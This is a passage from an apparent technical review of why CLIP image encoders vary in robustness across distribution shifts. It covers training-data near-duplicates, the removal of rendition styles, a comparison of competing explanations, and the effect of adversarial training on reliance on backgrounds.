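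The correlations are low partly because the models' effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 barely varied, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The standard models fell almost exactly on the fitted trend, and the best models trained on extra data beat it by only 1 to 2 points. CLIP is a better test because its effective robustness on natural shifts is much larger.

The CLIP results broadly agree with the 2020 finding, because CLIP's large gain in natural robustness did not extend to corrupted or restyled images. In the pilot study, CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 25 points higher than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, 13 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 4 higher on ObjectNet, but it scores lower on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet.

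How the CLIP encoders rank also depends on the test. ResNet-50x4 beats ViT-B/32 by 6 points on ObjectNet but trails it by 6 on ImageNet-C. Results on one synthetic test don't necessarily predict results on another, since four training methods that helped on ImageNet-C did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-D.

Rendered objects seem to be an exception, since Leinberger's rankings of encoders on them closely matched the rankings on ObjectNet. That comparison used accuracy, not effective robustness, so generally better encoders would rank higher on both and raise the correlation. But the rankings matched ObjectNet more closely than ImageNet, so general accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the match. The 2020 finding is best read as a result about altered pixels, and it doesn't show that every computer-made test fails to predict performance on photographs.

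### Near-duplicates in the training data

An obvious explanation for CLIP's uneven results is that it was trained on images similar to some of the test images. The pilot study tested this by removing those test images. Retraining CLIP without the similar training images is a stronger test, because the test set stays the same.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with LAION-400M. They first removed repeated images, which left 199 million. They then measured the similarity between two images as the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP encoder $\phi$. For a test image $t_i$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the similarity to the nearest training image is

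$$s_i(\mathcal{D})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\cos\big(\phi(t_i),\phi(x)\big).$$

The model was more accurate on more familiar sketches. It correctly classified 35% of the least familiar ones, which had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in LAION.

To test whether such images cause CLIP's robustness, the researchers removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set was. They also added the ImageNet training photographs to the data and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

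| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

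Retraining CLIP without the training images closest to the test images lowered its accuracy by about 5 points on sketches and 3 on ImageNet-R. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, about 30 points below the retrained CLIP. Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

They explain even less of its performance on photographs. LAION is no closer than ImageNet to the images in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or ImageNet-V2, so the rule removed only 140,000 to 270,000 images for each. Removing them changed accuracy on each set by at most 0.3 points.

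The nearly unchanged score on ImageNet-V2 supports the suspicion that the familiar test images removed in the pilot study were easy. However, the retrained model's training data still included ImageNet's own photographs, which are similar to those in ImageNet-V2.

### Whole visual styles

If sketches of dogs are removed from the training data, a model may still learn to recognise them from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Removing every sketch is a stricter test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) attempts to remove all renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures.

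They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. They kept an image only if the classifiers assigned it to one type at a threshold with 98% precision, and discarded the many ambiguous images. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 pruning, over 11 million, were renditions.

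The researchers again trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch, all on 57 million images. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on the cleaned sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
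| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A CLIP model trained without renditions does no worse on photographs than one trained on random web images, but it reaches only about 40% of that model's accuracy on most rendition test sets. This ratio was consistent across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the effect to persist in larger models, though the original CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

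Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs some exposure to a test image's style during training, but not close copies of the image. They also refine the earlier finding that varied training data makes CLIP robust. Varied photographs are enough for robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the training data must include sketches and artworks for CLIP to be robust on those.

Neither experiment tested generated images, so any prediction about them is an inference. The labelling rules for the second experiment counted high-quality renders as natural if they preserved fine texture. If CLIP's accuracy follows the same boundary, CLIP should recognise a photorealistic generated backpack about as easily as a photographed one, even if its encoder was trained before image generators were common. That matches CLIP's high accuracy on the unfiltered ImageNet-D pool. A generated picture in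 an unusual flat or abstract style should be much harder to recognise unless the training data included similar styles.

The experiments also imply that a modest number of training examples could remove a gap caused by an unfamiliar style. Consistent with this, ResNet-18 improved on ImageNet-D after fine-tuning on easy generated images, although it is an ordinary classifier and not a CLIP model.

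Familiarity of style can't fully explain the results, because the images CLIP misclassified in the pool came from the same generator and much the same prompts as those it got right. Running the natural-only model on the unfiltered pool would test the effect of familiarity directly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of image if people can label a small sample consistently. Researchers could therefore use it to filter generated images out of a recent web dataset, then train CLIP with and without them.

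### Which explanation fits which result?

Six explanations have some support, but each fails on at least one result that it would need to cover.

| Explanation | A result it explains | A result it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of difficult images | CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 46 points on ImageNet-D | CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 77 points when a digital word is added to unselected scenes |
| Similarity to training images | CLIP is very accurate on the unfiltered pool of photorealistic images | JPEG compression is common online but is one of CLIP's largest deficits on ImageNet-C |
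| Kind of visual change, such as its spatial frequency | Hardened encoders lose far more on fog than on JPEG compression | CLIP gains on class-label backgrounds and loses on caption backgrounds from the same generator |
| Label damage | ImageNet classifiers recognise fewer objects after LANCE has edited the background | CLIP scores 22% on ImageNet-D, where checkers reached 91% agreement |
| Conflict with expectation | Models identify a ceramic mug almost perfectly but often misjudge a furry one | CLIP loses 6 points on repainted backgrounds that follow the original caption |
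| Answer format | LLaVA-1.5's gap on ImageNet-D is much smaller than CLIP's | With the same two options, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 loses far more to misleading words than SigLIP does |

Answer format and selection are properties of the test, so their effects need to be ruled out before looking for a cause in the images. They explain most of the gap on ImageNet-D but almost none of the gap on images with misleading words. In the latter case, it is fairly clear that the words themselves are the cause, because handwritten and digitally added words mislead CLIP on mostly the same scenes.

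Gaps in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Missing context, distracting patterns and altered objects can together widen the gap, while extra clues to the object can cancel out their effects, as may happen with class-label backgrounds. A small gap or a gain therefore does not prove that the images are free of artefacts.

Rendered objects are the largest unexplained case among the tests without selection. OpenCLIP loses about 40 points on PUG's varied backgrounds. The high-quality renders that Mayilvahanan and colleagues classed as natural should cause little trouble by themselves, but game-engine objects may be cruder and often have odd backgrounds. Nobody has retrained CLIP without rendered images to see how much familiarity with them contributes.

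### Adversarial training and background cues

Adversarial training changes what an encoder relies on, so adversarially trained CLIP needs a separate explanation. It loses far more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, possibly because adversarial training makes encoders depend more on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this dependence in ImageNet classifiers but did not test CLIP.

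They began with a simple linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. Core features determine the answer, as an animal's body determines its species. Spurious features only tend to accompany it, as water accompanies ducks. For a model with weights $\theta$, they proved that the adversarial loss equals

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

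where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. The attack therefore adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the type of budget decides how to measure that size.

If the budget limits the total squared change to the image, then $p=q=2$. Putting a weight of 1 on a single core feature gives $\|\theta\|_2=1$, but splitting it equally between that feature and a correlated background feature gives 0.71, so using the background makes the model harder to attack. If the budget limits the largest change to any one value, as in TeCoA and FARE, then $q=1$ and the penalty is 1 in both cases. Using the background then lowers the penalty only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the core one. For example, a feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight.

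Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each type of budget. They used ImageNet-9 to measure how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for a standard network in nine of the ten models trained with the total-change budget, but in only five of the ten trained with the largest-change budget. For one ResNet-50 trained with the total-change budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

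The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto matching or mismatched scenes. All ten models trained with the total-change budget had a larger gap than the standard networks, but only six of the ten trained with the other budget did. Robust CLIP uses that other budget, and five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce. The direct evidence that this type of training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore weak, although the gaps tended to grow with the size of the budget.

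As adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell further. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the larger drop to background cues, because corruptions leave an object's usual background in place while ObjectNet replaces it. But ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

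Robust CLIP matches half of this pattern. In Wang and colleagues' scores, accuracy on ObjectNet is 91% of accuracy on ImageNet for standard CLIP, 85% for ΔCLIP, 62% for FARE4 and 53% for TeCoA4. ΔCLIP may lose less than FARE4 and TeCoA4 because its varied web images weakened the link between objects and their usual backgrounds. But FARE4 also makes LLaVA roughly twice as sensitive to corruptions, which keep the background, so reliance on backgrounds can't be the only damage.

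Results on repainted photographs give more specific support, though they also come from ResNets. Hardening these networks made vivid backgrounds much more harmful but barely changed the effect of caption backgrounds, as expected if the networks relied on typical surroundings. However, the loss of faint detail could produce the same pattern, and hardening made almost no difference on ImageNet-E's busy backgrounds.

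Adversarial training can improve an ordinary classifier on a natural shift where it makes CLIP worse. Taori and colleagues report that one adversarially trained ImageNet network scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than the same network without that training. The robust CLIP models FARE4 and TeCoA4 both scored lower on ImageNet-R than standard CLIP. The results may differ because CLIP had already learned from many artworks and drawings, while ImageNet contains very few. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could therefore weaken an ability that the ordinary classifier never had.

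If the background explanation is right, FARE and TeCoA should do fairly well on generated images when an object appears in its usual surroundings and badly when it doesn't. The only published scores for robust CLIP on fully generated images, from LangAdv, can't test this because the prompts changed the animals and their surroundings together. The unfiltered ImageNet-D pool could, since its prompts vary background, texture and material separately. Robust encoders should fall furthest behind standard CLIP on a backpack in a wheat field if they rely too much on backgrounds, or on a knitted backpack if their main problem is the loss of fine detail.
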